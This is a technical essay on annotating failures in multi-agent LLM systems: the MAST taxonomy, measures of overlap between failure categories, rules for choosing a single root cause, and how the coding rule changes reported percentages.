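The strict count is also debatable. It leaves out the checker, whose weak test let an existing error through but did not create one. But the planner's omission did not cause the weak test, so an annotator could call it causally distinct. When March is missing, a proper check is also the only single repair that could save the run, since it could catch both errors while the coder still had time to correct them. An annotator who asked which one thing to fix would choose mode 3.2, which would raise the strict count for that run to three.

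### What a set of labels leaves out

The main advantage of storing the full set of modes for each run is that it records *co-occurrence*, meaning which modes appear together. MAST's 14 modes form 91 pairs, and a researcher with the sets can count the runs that contain each pair, for instance to see how often a missing check accompanies withheld information. These counts can't be recovered from one label per run or from a published list of percentages.

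Marking every failure present does not record the order in which the failures happened. Suppose a planner in one run withholds a fact, and a checker later misses the resulting error. In another run, a checker passes a faulty component, and an agent later notices the fault but does not report it. Both runs get a 1 for information withholding and a 1 for verification failure. A developer would want to know which failure came first, but can find out only if the annotators also recorded the step for each label.

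The set also gives every mode the same weight, however serious the failure. An agent that ignores a minor formatting rule gets the same 1 for mode 1.1 as an agent that ignores the main point of the task. Some schemes add a severity rating, such as the high and medium impact labels in TRAIL. The confidence levels that Luan and colleagues use don't measure severity, because an annotator can be very confident that a trivial mistake occurred.

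The set of labels also does not show which of the failures caused the run to fail. Recording the step at which each failure occurred would not be enough to identify the cause, because the decisive mistake may come after earlier, harmless ones.

### The same labels on successful runs

One way to see whether a mode is strongly associated with failure is to look for it in successful runs. Most of these datasets don't allow that. Jiang and colleagues sampled only failed runs, Khatua and colleagues assigned symptoms only to failed runs, and Luan and colleagues excluded their 64 successful runs before annotation began.

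Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared both groups in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*. They applied MAST to agents that diagnose IT incidents, using three language models. Each agent worked alone, alternating between reasoning and calling tools. The table gives the share of runs marked for mode 3.3, incorrect verification.

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
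| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% | 52 points |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% | 40 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% | 44 points |

Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained an incorrect verification, so this failure mode is not enough to make a run fail. Runs can also fail without it, as about a third of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs did.

The incorrect verification label is still informative, though less so than the 94% suggests. In 100 failed and 100 successful runs by GPT-OSS-120B, the annotator would mark 94 failures and 50 successes, so 65% of the marked runs would be failures, compared with 50% of all runs. For the same number of Gemini 3 Flash runs, 66 of the 80 marked runs, or about 83%, would be failures. The label is therefore a better warning sign for Gemini 3 Flash, even though it applies to fewer of that model's failed runs. Someone who had labelled only the failed runs would probably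 have concluded the opposite.

Even a large difference does not establish a cause. A difficult incident can make the right answer harder both to find and to check, which would produce a difference even if better checking never turned a failure into a success. The definition of mode 3.3 also adds to the difference, because any check that approved a failed run's final answer was incorrect, while in a successful run an annotator can mark the mode only for a bad check on something earlier in the run.

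Step repetition has a much weaker connection with failure. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates in successful and failed runs were 71% and 59%, but the paper's wording leaves it unclear which is which. Jha and colleagues suggest that some repetition may be a natural part of exploring a problem. But they also report that most repeated tool calls were loops in which the agent retried a failed call, and that they found no case where repeating a call helped. Repetition could be unhelpful and still have only a weak connection with failure if agents often waste steps and then recover.

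This comparison undermines a conclusion that Jha and colleagues draw from the labels. They propose a system in which ordinary code, instead of the language model, tracks the investigation and decides when to stop. They argue that this eliminates MAST's design and verification failures, which they put at 44.2% and 23.5%, or "over two-thirds of observed failures". But step repetition alone accounts for 15.7 of the 44.2 percentage points, and by their own analysis it does little to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, so removing it might save time without making many more runs succeed.

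The percentages are doubtful too. Jha and colleagues present them as rates in their own runs, but the three category totals match those that Cemri and colleagues published for multi-agent teams. The percentages also include 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input, although these agents worked alone. The figures probably come from the earlier study. In Jha and colleagues' tests, the new system did perform much better than the single agents, which is better evidence for the design than the share of labels it was supposed to eliminate.

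## Measuring how far categories overlap

Once annotators have recorded every label that applies to each run, researchers can count the runs that two categories share. They usually convert that count into a single measure of overlap. The choice of measure matters because one can be zero while another is high for the same runs.

### Four measures

Suppose annotators have coded 100 failed runs for design failures and for misalignment, with a yes or no for each.

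| | Misalignment | No misalignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design failure** | a = 30 | b = 30 | 60 |
| **No design failure** | c = 20 | d = 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The *phi correlation* compares the number of shared runs with the number that chance would produce:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes/no values. It is 1 when two categories occur in exactly the same runs, 0 when one doesn't help predict the other, and negative when they occur together less often than by chance. In the table, ad and bc are both 600, so phi is 0.

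The *Jaccard index* is the number of runs with both categories divided by the number with at least one:

J = a / (a + b + c)

Here the index is 30/80, or 0.375. Mutually exclusive categories would score 0. The index ignores d, the runs with neither category, but it tends to be high for any two common categories, even if they are unrelated.

A *conditional frequency* is the share of runs with one category that also have the other. Swapping the two categories can change the result. Of the runs with a design failure, a / (a + b) = 50% also have misalignment, while of the runs with misalignment, a / (a + c) = 60% also have a design failure.

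*Labels per run* is the total number of labels divided by the number of runs. It can't be calculated from this table, which counts a run once under design whether it has one design mode or three. The average number of *categories* per run is more informative about overlap, because it can't exceed 1 if the categories are exclusive. Here it is 1.1, so some runs must have more than one category.

### MAST's correlations

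Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports correlations of 0.17 to 0.32 between MAST's categories and at most 0.63 between individual modes. It concludes that the categories capture "distinct aspects of MAS failures with limited overlap". The correlations support the claim that the categories are distinct, but not the claim that their overlap is limited.

Suppose two categories each occur in half of all runs and have a phi correlation of 0.32, the highest of the published values. Then 66% of the runs with one category also have the other, compared with 34% of the runs without it. At a phi of 0.17, the figures are 58.5% and 41.5%. Someone who knows only that a run has a design failure can't say with confidence whether it also has a verification failure. Each category therefore adds information, whereas it would add little if the correlation were 0.9.

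Categories can overlap heavily even when they are poor predictors of each other. Suppose three categories are independent and occur in 60%, 50% and 40% of runs. Then 12% of runs have all three (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4) and another 38% have exactly two, so half of the runs fit more than one category. A positive correlation increases the overlap. If the correlation (phi) between the two most common categories were 0.32 instead of 0, the share of runs with both would rise from 30% to about 38%.

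Exclusive categories would have negative correlations, because a run that has one can't have the other. If p and q are the shares of runs in two exclusive categories, a is zero and the formula becomes:

φ = −√(pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)))

If each run had exactly one category, in MAST's published proportions of 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%, phi would be about −0.61 between design and misalignment, −0.49 between design and verification, and −0.38 between misalignment and verification. All three published values are positive, so across all the runs, each pair of categories occurs together more often than it would by chance.

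The correlations may describe a smaller set of runs than the proportions do, because the same correlations appear in the second version of the paper, which covers about 200 traces, and in the third, which covers more than 1,600. The second version's proportions (41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%) would give correlations of −0.65, −0.44 and −0.40, so the conclusion is the same.

### Other sources of a positive correlation

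The published matrices don't show whether the correlated values are yes/no answers or label counts. Elsewhere, Cemri and colleagues report averages of 1.06 design failures and 1.01 misalignment failures per run for AG2, a framework for building agent teams, on a general-knowledge test. Yes/no values can't average more than 1, so those figures are counts. If the matrices also use counts, a correlation of 0.32 means runs with more design labels tend to have more misalignment labels. Mutually exclusive categories would still correlate negatively, because any run with labels in one would have none in the other.

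Successful runs can produce a positive correlation too. Adding 100 successful runs with neither kind of failure to the table above raises d from 20 to 120 and phi from 0 to 0.38, which is higher than any of the published category correlations. The Jaccard index (0.375) and the conditional frequencies don't change. The effect would be smaller with real successful runs, because they also have labels. In the paper's figures for ChatDev, successful runs average 1.0 labels and failed runs 1.35. Because MAST's data include successful runs, the categories could be less correlated among failures than they are overall.

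Mixing different systems has a similar effect. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev with two open models, CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion). The counts imply 100 runs for each. Reasoning-action mismatch occurred in 93 runs with CodeLlama and 20 with Qwen, and incorrect verification in 69 and 12, respectively. Even if the two modes were independent within each model, combining the 200 runs would give a phi of 0.43, because CodeLlama makes both mistakes far more often than Qwen.

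Combining runs from different systems can also hide an overlap. With Qwen, step repetition occurred in 96 ChatDev runs and 35 MetaGPT runs, while incomplete verification occurred in 16 ChatDev runs and 51 MetaGPT runs. If these modes were independent within each system, combining the systems would still give a phi of −0.24.

The differences between systems in MAST's data are large. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 851 of the traces by *topology*, the pattern in which agents pass information to one another. ChatDev's agents work in a chain, Magentic-One's report to a central orchestrator, and MetaGPT's share a pool of messages. The mix of failure modes differed strongly between these topologies (χ² = 409.9, p ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰). The test probably overstates the certainty, because it treats several labels from one run as separate observations. Each system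 also has only one topology, so the difference could come from anything else that distinguishes the systems. Whatever the cause, large differences between systems can distort the correlations.

Another of their tests suggests that much of the labelling can be predicted from the system alone. Liu and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features such as a trace's length, number of lines, topology and a few keywords. On new tasks from the same three systems, its F1 score, averaged over the 14 modes, was 49 out of 100. GPT-5.4, which read the traces themselves, scored 37. On traces from a system it had not been trained on, the simple model's score fell to 23, and it mostly predicted the two modes most frequent in its training data. It had apparently learned which failures are common in each system more than how to recognise a failure.

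Researchers could avoid both problems by calculating correlations separately for each system and using only failed runs.

### Overlap that the counts make unavoidable

Published totals sometimes prove that categories overlap, even without the labels for individual runs. If one category applies to 97 of 100 runs and another to 93, at least 90 runs must be in both, because only three are outside the first and only seven are outside the second. In general, if two categories apply to n₁ and n₂ of N runs, at least n₁ + n₂ − N runs are in both. With a third category that applies to n₃ runs, at least n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2N runs are in all three. If either formula gives zero or less, the totals don't guarantee that kind of overlap.

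A category occurs in at least as many runs as its most frequent failure mode. We can use this to calculate the minimum overlap between categories for the runs with open models, assuming each row covers 100 runs.

| System and model | Labels per run | Runs in two or more categories | Runs in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, CodeLlama | 8.0 | At least 90 | At least 59 |
| MetaGPT, CodeLlama | 5.8 | At least 56 | At least 12 |
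| ChatDev, Qwen | 2.9 | At least 16 | No minimum |
| MetaGPT, Qwen | 2.1 | At least 1 | No minimum |

For ChatDev with CodeLlama, the most frequent modes in the three categories occur in 97, 93 and 69 runs, so at least 59 runs have all three. CodeLlama is a small, weak model, so these runs are an extreme case. The low minimums for Qwen mean only that its totals are possible with little overlap, and its failures may still overlap often.

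The CodeLlama runs also show that phi is not very informative for very common failures. Step repetition (97 runs) and reasoning-action mismatch (93) share between 90 and 93 runs. Phi is −0.05 if they share 90 and 0.64 if they share 93, so three runs can make the two failures look either unrelated or strongly linked. The Jaccard index is at least 0.90 in both cases.

A language model assigned all of those labels and may have assigned too many. But human annotators have also found heavy overlap. Of the 536 failed runs that Luan and colleagues studied, 439 had a task-constraint violation and 466 had an inconsistency between plan, action and outcome. At least 369 runs must therefore have had both, which is 69% of all the failed runs and 84% of those with a constraint violation. The two categories are based on modes 1.1 and 2.6, which MAST puts under design and misalignment respectively.

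If the two categories were independent, about 382 runs would be expected to have both, so phi can be slightly negative despite this much overlap. The figures also depend on the coding rule, which placed all of a run's labels at a single step.

The average number of failure modes per failed run doesn't show how those modes are related. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini 3 Flash's failures on IT incidents as typically isolated and GPT-OSS-120B's as cascading, with an early mismatch leading to further errors. It places Kimi K2, with an average of 4.7 modes per failed run, between the two. But Gemini's average of 2.6 is hard to reconcile with a single isolated failure, and GPT-OSS-120B's average of 5.3 doesn't show that one mode led to another.

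Their rates for individual modes are better evidence of overlap. Sebin and colleagues found reasoning-action mismatch in 92% of Kimi K2's failed runs, and Jha and colleagues found incorrect verification in 83%. If both figures describe the same runs, at least 75% of them had both misalignment and verification labels, even though the agent was working alone.

### What the public labels can settle

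The best measure of overlap would be a count of how many runs fall into one, two or all three categories. MAST's public dataset makes this count possible because it has 14 yes/no fields for each of its 1,642 traces, but the paper reports correlations instead.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, a copy of the dataset on a benchmark site, gives an average for each combination of system and model. A 1 here means a failure mode is present, although the site's general legend calls it "correct", so the systems at the top of the list have the most failures. Multiplying each average by 14 gives the average number of failure labels per run, if no fields are blank.

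| System and model | Average per field | Labels per run |
|---|---|---|
| AG2, Claude | 0.2061 | 2.9 |
| AG2, GPT-4o | 0.1975 | 2.8 |
| MetaGPT, Claude | 0.1743 | 2.4 |
| Magentic-One, GPT-4o | 0.1733 | 2.4 |
| ChatDev, GPT-4o | 0.1544 | 2.2 |
| MetaGPT, GPT-4o | 0.1544 | 2.2 |
| AppWorld, GPT-4o | 0.0881 | 1.2 |
| OpenManus, GPT-4o | 0.0881 | 1.2 |
| HyperAgent, Claude | 0.0881 | 1.2 |

Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of the dataset lists only 1,242 traces, and the lab doesn't explain why 400 are missing. The copy most likely leaves out the 400 runs with open models, since neither Qwen nor CodeLlama appears in the list. It may have been made from an earlier release, as the project's own page, *MAST*, once described a dataset of "over 1K" annotated traces. Without the CodeLlama runs, the copy has fewer labels per run than the full dataset.

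A more serious problem is that three systems have the same average, 0.0881, and two others share 0.1544. The paper's figures for ChatDev and MetaGPT make coincidence unlikely. Cemri and colleagues give the percentage of successful and failed runs with each mode. The percentages fit 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev, and 12 and 18 for MetaGPT. Both add up to 30 runs, the number of tasks in ProgramDev, the programming benchmark used for these systems.

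The figures for the two systems, converted back into runs, are the same for all 14 modes. Both have seven runs with mode 1.1, six with 1.3, four with 2.6, seven with 3.3, and so on, for a total of 37 labels. Only the division between successes and failures differs. An average of 37 labels in 30 runs is 0.0881 per field, the same figure as in Stanford's copy for AppWorld, OpenManus and HyperAgent.

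The simplest explanation is that somebody accidentally attached one set of labels to several systems. The totals can't prove this, and the error, if there is one, may affect only some of the runs. Such an error would not explain the differences Liu and colleagues found, because shared labels would make systems look more alike. But it would make any count of overlapping categories unreliable for the affected systems, whose labels would belong to other runs. Before counting overlaps with the public labels, a researcher should compare the label sets across systems and check a sample against the traces.

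## Choosing one root cause

Categories don't overlap if annotators give each failed run only one label. In *root-cause coding*, that label is the category of the fault they judge to have caused the failure. But a failed run often contains several mistakes, so annotators need a rule for choosing one. Researchers have proposed different rules, which can put the same run in different categories.

### Three rules

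*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When collection, which names one responsible agent and one *decisive step* for each of 184 failed runs. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. To find it, an annotator imagines the agent acting correctly at a given step and judges whether the team would then have succeeded. More than one step can pass this test, so *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) takes the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

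For *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators first marked every failure in a run, meaning every point at which an agent did not make progress toward a correct outcome. They then chose as the root cause the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover, and gave the run one of nine categories according to what went wrong there. The paper also calls this the first "unrecoverable" failure, which is not quite the same thing, because a team may fail to recover from a mistake that it could easily have corrected.

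In their first stage, they found 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One runs, or 6.7 per run. They kept only one per run as the root cause, so the single label left out most of the failures. In 39 customer-service runs by a single agent, they found only 52 failures, or 1.3 per run, so there was much less to choose from.

Wang and colleagues look for the origin, which they define as the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. This definition doesn't require that correcting the fault would have saved the run. It excludes errors that the agents repaired, even serious ones.

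### One run with three answers

Suppose a shop owner asks a team of agents to pay a supplier the balance for March. She says the supplier's statement is in the accounts folder. The paying agent has instructions to check every amount against the shop's ledger, which shows the correct balance.

| Step | What happens | MAST mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner gives the task to the planner | None |
| 2 | The searcher looks in the downloads folder instead and reports that there is no statement | 1.1 Disobey task specification |
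| 3 | The planner has the searcher collect the separate invoices from the owner's email | None |
| 4 | The planner assumes, without asking, that the invoices already allow for returned goods | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification |
| 5 | The coder adds up the invoices correctly, but the total is too high | None |
| 6 | The payer skips the comparison with the ledger and sends the money, which nobody can get back | 3.2 No or incomplete verification |

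The three rules lead to three different steps, and each step belongs to a different MAST category.

| Rule | Step | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction would have avoided the failure | 2 | Design |
| Earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure | 4 | Misalignment |
| First failure from which the team cannot recover | 6 | Verification |

If the searcher had opened the right folder at step 2, the team would have had the exact balance and would never have added up the invoices. But the planner found another source at step 3, so the team could continue without the missing statement. The false assumption at step 4 persisted and made the payment too large, but any agent could have corrected it until step 6, when the money left the account.

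Two of these answers are debatable. The team needed the invoices only because of the searcher's mistake, so the consequences of that mistake arguably did reach the failure. The recovery rule's answer is step 4 if the rule means the first failure from which the team *did not* recover, rather than *could not*.

### Differences in real runs

Wang and colleagues compared their origins with the human-labelled decisive steps in 88 runs from Who&When. The two matched in 40 runs (45%). The origin came earlier in 37 (42%), by a median of three steps, and later in 11 (13%).

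When the origin came earlier, it was usually because the team's plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. The two rules can still pick the same step. If correcting the assumption would have saved the run, the step that introduced it was also the earliest to pass the Who&When test, and the human annotators may have overlooked it. The rules pick different steps only if a later agent would have made the same mistake without the assumption.

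Wang and colleagues checked the 11 later origins by hand. In most of them, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different, uncorrected fault led to the failure. The payment run follows this pattern.

The two steps were at most one apart in 59% of the runs (66% for CaptainAgent and 45% for Magentic-One). Magentic-One's 45% is arguably more impressive because its runs are longer, with a median of 33 steps against CaptainAgent's 9. A random guess would fall within one step of the right answer about 9% of the time in a 33-step run and about a third of the time in a 9-step run.

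The comparison can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the rules, because Claude identified the origins and people identified the decisive steps. To measure the effect of the rules alone, the same annotators would have to apply both rules to the same runs.

Barke and colleagues describe a run in which the gap was much larger. A Magentic-One team needed information from some documents. Who&When puts the failure at step 3, where the web surfer could not reliably open them. The orchestrator later switched to the file surfer. At step 33, the file surfer tried to read a nonexistent file, although it had saved the document under another path. Barke and colleagues choose step 33 because the team had worked around the earlier problem.

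Barke and colleagues present the choice of step 3 as a mistake in Who&When, but it can be correct under that collection's own rule, because the team would not have needed the file surfer if the web surfer had opened the documents. The choice of step also changes the category. Barke and colleagues classify the web surfer's failure to download the document as not following instructions, and the file surfer's use of a nonexistent path as inventing information.

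### When a checker misses an earlier mistake

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues argue that a checker should be the last line of defence, and that blaming it alone would hide problems in earlier stages. They write that if a failure begins earlier and the checker misses it, MAST "correctly attributes the failure to its origin, not merely as a verification failure".

MAST's annotation procedure does not do this, because annotators mark every mode present without recording which came first. The statement fits the procedure only if "not merely" means that verification is one label among several. In that case, the labels include the origin of the failure but do not identify it as the cause.

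If annotators gave each run one label for its origin, they would rarely use modes 3.2 and 3.3. A missed check matters only when there is already a mistake to catch, so the origin nearly always comes before the check. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, each of these two modes applied to 44 runs, but only 9 runs had their origin in the phase where agents verify results and decide whether they are done.

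Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, take the opposite approach to the one Cemri and colleagues state. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs by CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the software-fixing system SWE-Agent. If an agent states something false and a checker responsible for catching such errors lets it through, they attribute the failure to the checker.

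Their general rule is to choose the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Let T≤t be the run up to step t, let T′ be a possible continuation, and let Ω be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. The failure step is then

t* = min { t : Ω(T≤t ⊕ T′) = 0 for every feasible T′ }

where ⊕ joins the continuation to the run so far. As long as one feasible continuation succeeds, failure isn't yet inevitable.

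This definition is hard to apply literally. A language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a later agent might notice almost any mistake by luck, and failure would often become inevitable only at the end of the run. Chen and colleagues therefore also consider the agents' roles, and treat a mistake as recoverable while a later agent still has the explicit job of catching it.

Under that condition, the label depends partly on how the developer assigned the roles. Suppose a researcher agent invents a date and the team reports it. Without a checker, the researcher gets the label. If the developer adds a checker that approves everything, the checker gets the label instead, even though the researcher made the same mistake and the user received the same wrong answer. The label is useful to someone who wants to know which agent failed at its job, but the change doesn't mean the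 researcher improved.

### Failures with more than one cause

Some failures result from more than one mistake. In the second version of the invoice run, the planner left out the clause about cancelled invoices and the coder left out March. Neither mistake passes the Who&When test, because the total would still be wrong if only one were corrected. Only the checker's step passes, so an annotator who followed the test strictly would blame the checker rather than the two agents that made the total wrong.

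Other failures happen only when two faults combine. Suppose a planner tells a coder to use the exchange rate for 4/5, meaning 4 May, and the coder reads it as 5 April without asking. The run would have succeeded if the planner had written the month as a word or if the coder had asked, so both steps pass the test. Choosing the planner's step because it came first is a convention, and doesn't mean the planner's fault contributed more.

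In the invoice case, either fault alone makes the run fail. In the date case, the run fails only if both faults are present. The test starts with both faults present and removes one at a time. In the invoice case, the run still fails whichever fault is removed, so neither counts as a cause. In the date case, removing either fault prevents the failure, so both count as causes.

In 34 of their 95 failed runs (36%), Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault whose effects also reached the failure. In 8 of the 34, the second fault was in the harness. This figure of 36% does not measure how many of the faults would have caused the failure on their own. It may also understate the share of runs with several causes, because a second fault counted only if Claude judged from the trace that it was independent of the first.

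Researchers can test a suspected cause by correcting it and running the system again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *AgenTracer*, used such replays to label failed runs automatically, along with faults that they inserted themselves. A single replay is weak evidence, though. If a team succeeds in 40% of attempts anyway, it may succeed after a correction that made no difference. The relevant quantity is the difference between two success rates:

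effect of a correction = P(success with the correction) − P(success without it)

Both rates should come from repeated runs that start at the same point. Measured this way, two steps can each have a partial effect, and there may be no natural cutoff that separates the root cause from the other steps.

Chen and colleagues also used replays in one of the automated methods they tested. A language model proposed up to three suspect steps, and the method changed the input at each one and checked the next three steps for improvement. Chen and colleagues did not continue the runs to the end because they had found that even a good correction might not lead to success over a long run, which they blame on problems in the design of the whole system. Correcting any one step in such a run may not be enough, so the counterfactual test may find no decisive step.

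### Disagreement among experts

Even experts who read the same run often choose different steps as the root cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this disagreement can be information worth keeping, though researchers usually treat it as an error to remove from the labels. In the paper's example, one analyst expects a team to start by searching the web, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. They place the failure at different steps because they disagree about what the team should have done.

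Their benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 runs, 169 by Magentic-One and 120 by CaptainAgent. The researchers hired three people with at least five years' experience in AI, after interviewing them and testing them on sample runs. Each expert read every run and could mark any number of steps as having led to the failure. For each marked step, they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done. The researchers deliberately did not tell the experts what a correct run looks like.

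Of the steps marked by at least one of the three experts, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. When an expert marked a step, there was therefore about a 48% chance that a given colleague had marked it too.

The benchmark keeps every expert's marks and ranks a run's steps by how many experts chose them. A developer can start with the steps that all three experts marked, then read the reasons for the others. The full set of marks preserves disagreements that a single label would hide, including cases where two different repairs might work.

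But each of these failures could still have a single root cause, because the percentages describe steps rather than runs. If the average run had about six marked steps, 16.2% would be enough for every run to have one step that all three experts marked. The experts could also differ in how strict they were. Someone who marks ten minor slips and someone who marks only the worst one may still agree on which mistake mattered most. When only one expert marked a step, that expert may have viewed the task differently or the other two may have missed something, and only the written reasons can settle which.

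Chen and colleagues wanted one agreed answer for each run in TraceElephant. Three annotators with at least a year's experience of building and debugging multi-agent systems each named one agent and one step, and noted whether they were certain. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps in this first round. The annotators then discussed every run about which anyone was uncertain until all three agreed, without taking a majority vote. Finally, they checked samples of one another's labels and reopened inconsistent cases.

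The first-round figures are the better evidence, because people can reach unanimity by adopting a convention or deferring to a colleague. An alpha of 0.64 is well above chance but leaves considerable disagreement, even among annotators who shared a definition and had to choose exactly one step. It isn't directly comparable with the 48% in MP-Bench, where the experts had no shared definition and didn't have to choose exactly one step.

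Barke and colleagues found still higher agreement, with an average kappa of 0.89 for three annotators on 30 runs. Their annotators used a checklist of yes/no questions to separate the nine categories. A detailed checklist probably helps people agree, but their agreement doesn't show that a failure had only one cause, because they also use the checklist to choose between defensible answers.

Missing information can also cause disagreement. Who&When records what agents wrote but not the full input each agent received. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the dataset's 184 runs. Better records can resolve these disagreements, but not a disagreement about whether the team should have searched the web first.

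Both problems may help explain why language models have done badly at finding the decisive step. The best method in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. In and colleagues blame benchmarks that accept only one answer. On MP-Bench, they scored models from 0 to 1 on how well each model's ranking of steps matched the experts' rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One runs, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on CaptainAgent runs, where random rankings scored 0.31.

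These scores show that the models' choices have a lot in common with the experts'. They do not show that accepting several answers explains the difference from the earlier study, because the models, the runs and the measure also differed. Chen and colleagues tested the other explanation in a more controlled way, keeping one correct step per run and varying what GPT-4o could see. With the complete record, GPT-4o found the correct step in 28% of runs. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it found the correct step in 16%, close to the results on Who&When. Missing information therefore accounts for part of the difficulty, but even with the complete record, the model chose a different step from the annotators in more than two-thirds of runs.

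The search method can also favour one selection rule over another. In one method that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested, the model reads a run step by step and stops at the first step it considers a mistake, so it tends to stop at an early error even if the team later recovers. In another, the model repeatedly chooses the half of the run that contains the mistake, which works poorly if each half contains a cause.

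### Crashes that no agent caused

A rule that always names an agent as the root cause cannot correctly label a failure that came from outside the team. For example, 26 of Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs crashed when the provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator. Wang and colleagues found no such crashes in the other 126 runs, which were all by CaptainAgent.

Of the 25 crashed runs in which the harness supplied the final answer, Who&When attributes 4 to the orchestrator and 21 to other agents, mostly the web surfer. Annotators could not choose the provider or the harness because the label must be an agent's name. A program that learned to name the web surfer would score well on these runs without detecting the crash.

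The 21 labels may be right. The web surfer may already have sent the team in a hopeless direction, in which case the crash only ended a run that was going to fail anyway. Under the Who&When rule, the annotator would have to judge whether the team would have succeeded if the filter had accepted the call. The annotator can't determine this from the trace, because it stops at the crash.

Barke and colleagues have a category for such events, "Guardrails Triggered", which also covers paywalls, login pages and similar barriers. They assigned it to 9 of the 44 Magentic-One runs they drew from Who&When. Their sample leaves out 14 of the collection's 58 Magentic-One runs, so it must include at least 12 of the 26 crashes. A random sample would include about 20. They must therefore have chosen a different root cause for at least 3 crashed runs, and probably for about 11 or more.

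In one of these runs, the orchestrator wrongly believed that the team had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that belief. The filter blocked a call much later, at step 51. The annotators chose the false belief as the root cause. Barke and colleagues' diagnostic program chose the block, which they count as an error because the false belief had already put the run on the wrong course.

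## How the coding rule changes the percentages

Annotators can mark every failure in a run or choose one root cause, and both methods produce percentages. "Verification, 43%" could therefore mean that 43% of the runs had a verification failure, that 43% of all labels were for verification, or that 43% of the runs had their root cause there. For the same set of runs, the figure can be 100% by one of these measures and 10% by another.

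### Four ways of counting

The *share of runs* is the fraction of coded runs with at least one label in a category. The *share of labels* is the fraction of all labels that are in the category. The *share of root causes* is the fraction of coded runs whose single root cause belongs to the category. *Fractional counting* gives each run a total weight of one, split equally among its labels, so each label on a run with three labels counts as a third.

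For one category, let xᵢ be 1 if run i has a label in it and 0 if not. Let rᵢ be 1 if the run's root cause is in the category and 0 if not, and let kᵢ be the number of categories marked for the run. For N runs:

| Measure | Formula | Do the categories add up to 100%? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | Σxᵢ / N | Not if runs can have several labels |
| Share of labels | Σxᵢ / Σkᵢ | Yes |
| Share of root causes | Σrᵢ / N | Yes |
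| Fractional share | Σ(xᵢ / kᵢ) / N | Yes |

Suppose annotators have coded ten failed runs for design, misalignment and verification, and have also chosen a root cause for each run.

| Number of runs | Root cause | Categories marked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Design | Design, misalignment, verification |
| 3 | Misalignment | Misalignment, verification |
| 2 | Design | Design, verification |
| 1 | Verification | Verification |

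The ten runs have 23 labels. Every run has a verification label, so verification accounts for 100% of runs and 43% of labels (10 of 23). It is the root cause in only one run, or 10%. The fractional share splits each run equally among its labels, so verification gets a third of each of the first four runs, half of each of the next five, and all of the last, for a total of 4.83 runs, or 48%.

| Measure | Design | Misalignment | Verification |
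|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Share of labels | 26% | 30% | 43% |
| Share of root causes | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Fractional share | 23% | 28% | 48% |

Verification is the largest category and design the smallest on every measure except root causes, where the two swap places. Both the second and third rows are correct, but a developer who saw only the second would work on the checker, while one who saw only the third would rewrite the brief.

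The share of labels gives more weight to runs with more labels. Each of the four runs with three labels supplies 13% of the total, and the run with one label supplies 4%. Fractional counting gives every run an equal 10%. It does not estimate causes, though, because it splits each run equally among its labels by convention. A checker that missed an existing error gets as large a share of the run as the agent that made the error.

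The percentages also depend on when annotators think a label is justified. Suppose they stop marking verification when the check only missed an existing error, which leaves that label on just one of the ten runs. The 14 remaining labels are 43% design, 50% misalignment and 7% verification. Misalignment is now the largest category, which it wasn't on any of the four earlier measures.

### Splitting a category

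The number of failure modes in a category affects its share of labels. Suppose the researchers split design into two modes, an unclear brief and a badly defined role, and annotators find both in each of the six runs with a design label. Design would then have 12 labels out of 29.

| Measure for design | One mode | Two modes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 60% | 60% |
| Share of labels | 26% | 41% |
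| Share of root causes | 60% | 60% |
| Fractional share, divided among modes | 23% | 33% |

Design goes from the smallest share of labels to the largest, although the runs are the same. Misalignment falls from 30% to 24% and verification from 43% to 34% because the total number of labels has grown.

This happens only if the new modes occur together. If each of the six runs had just one of them, design would still have six labels. The share of labels is therefore most sensitive to modes that annotators tend to mark as a pair, including those whose definitions overlap. A researcher who has the labels for individual runs can avoid the problem by counting each category at most once per run before calculating percentages.

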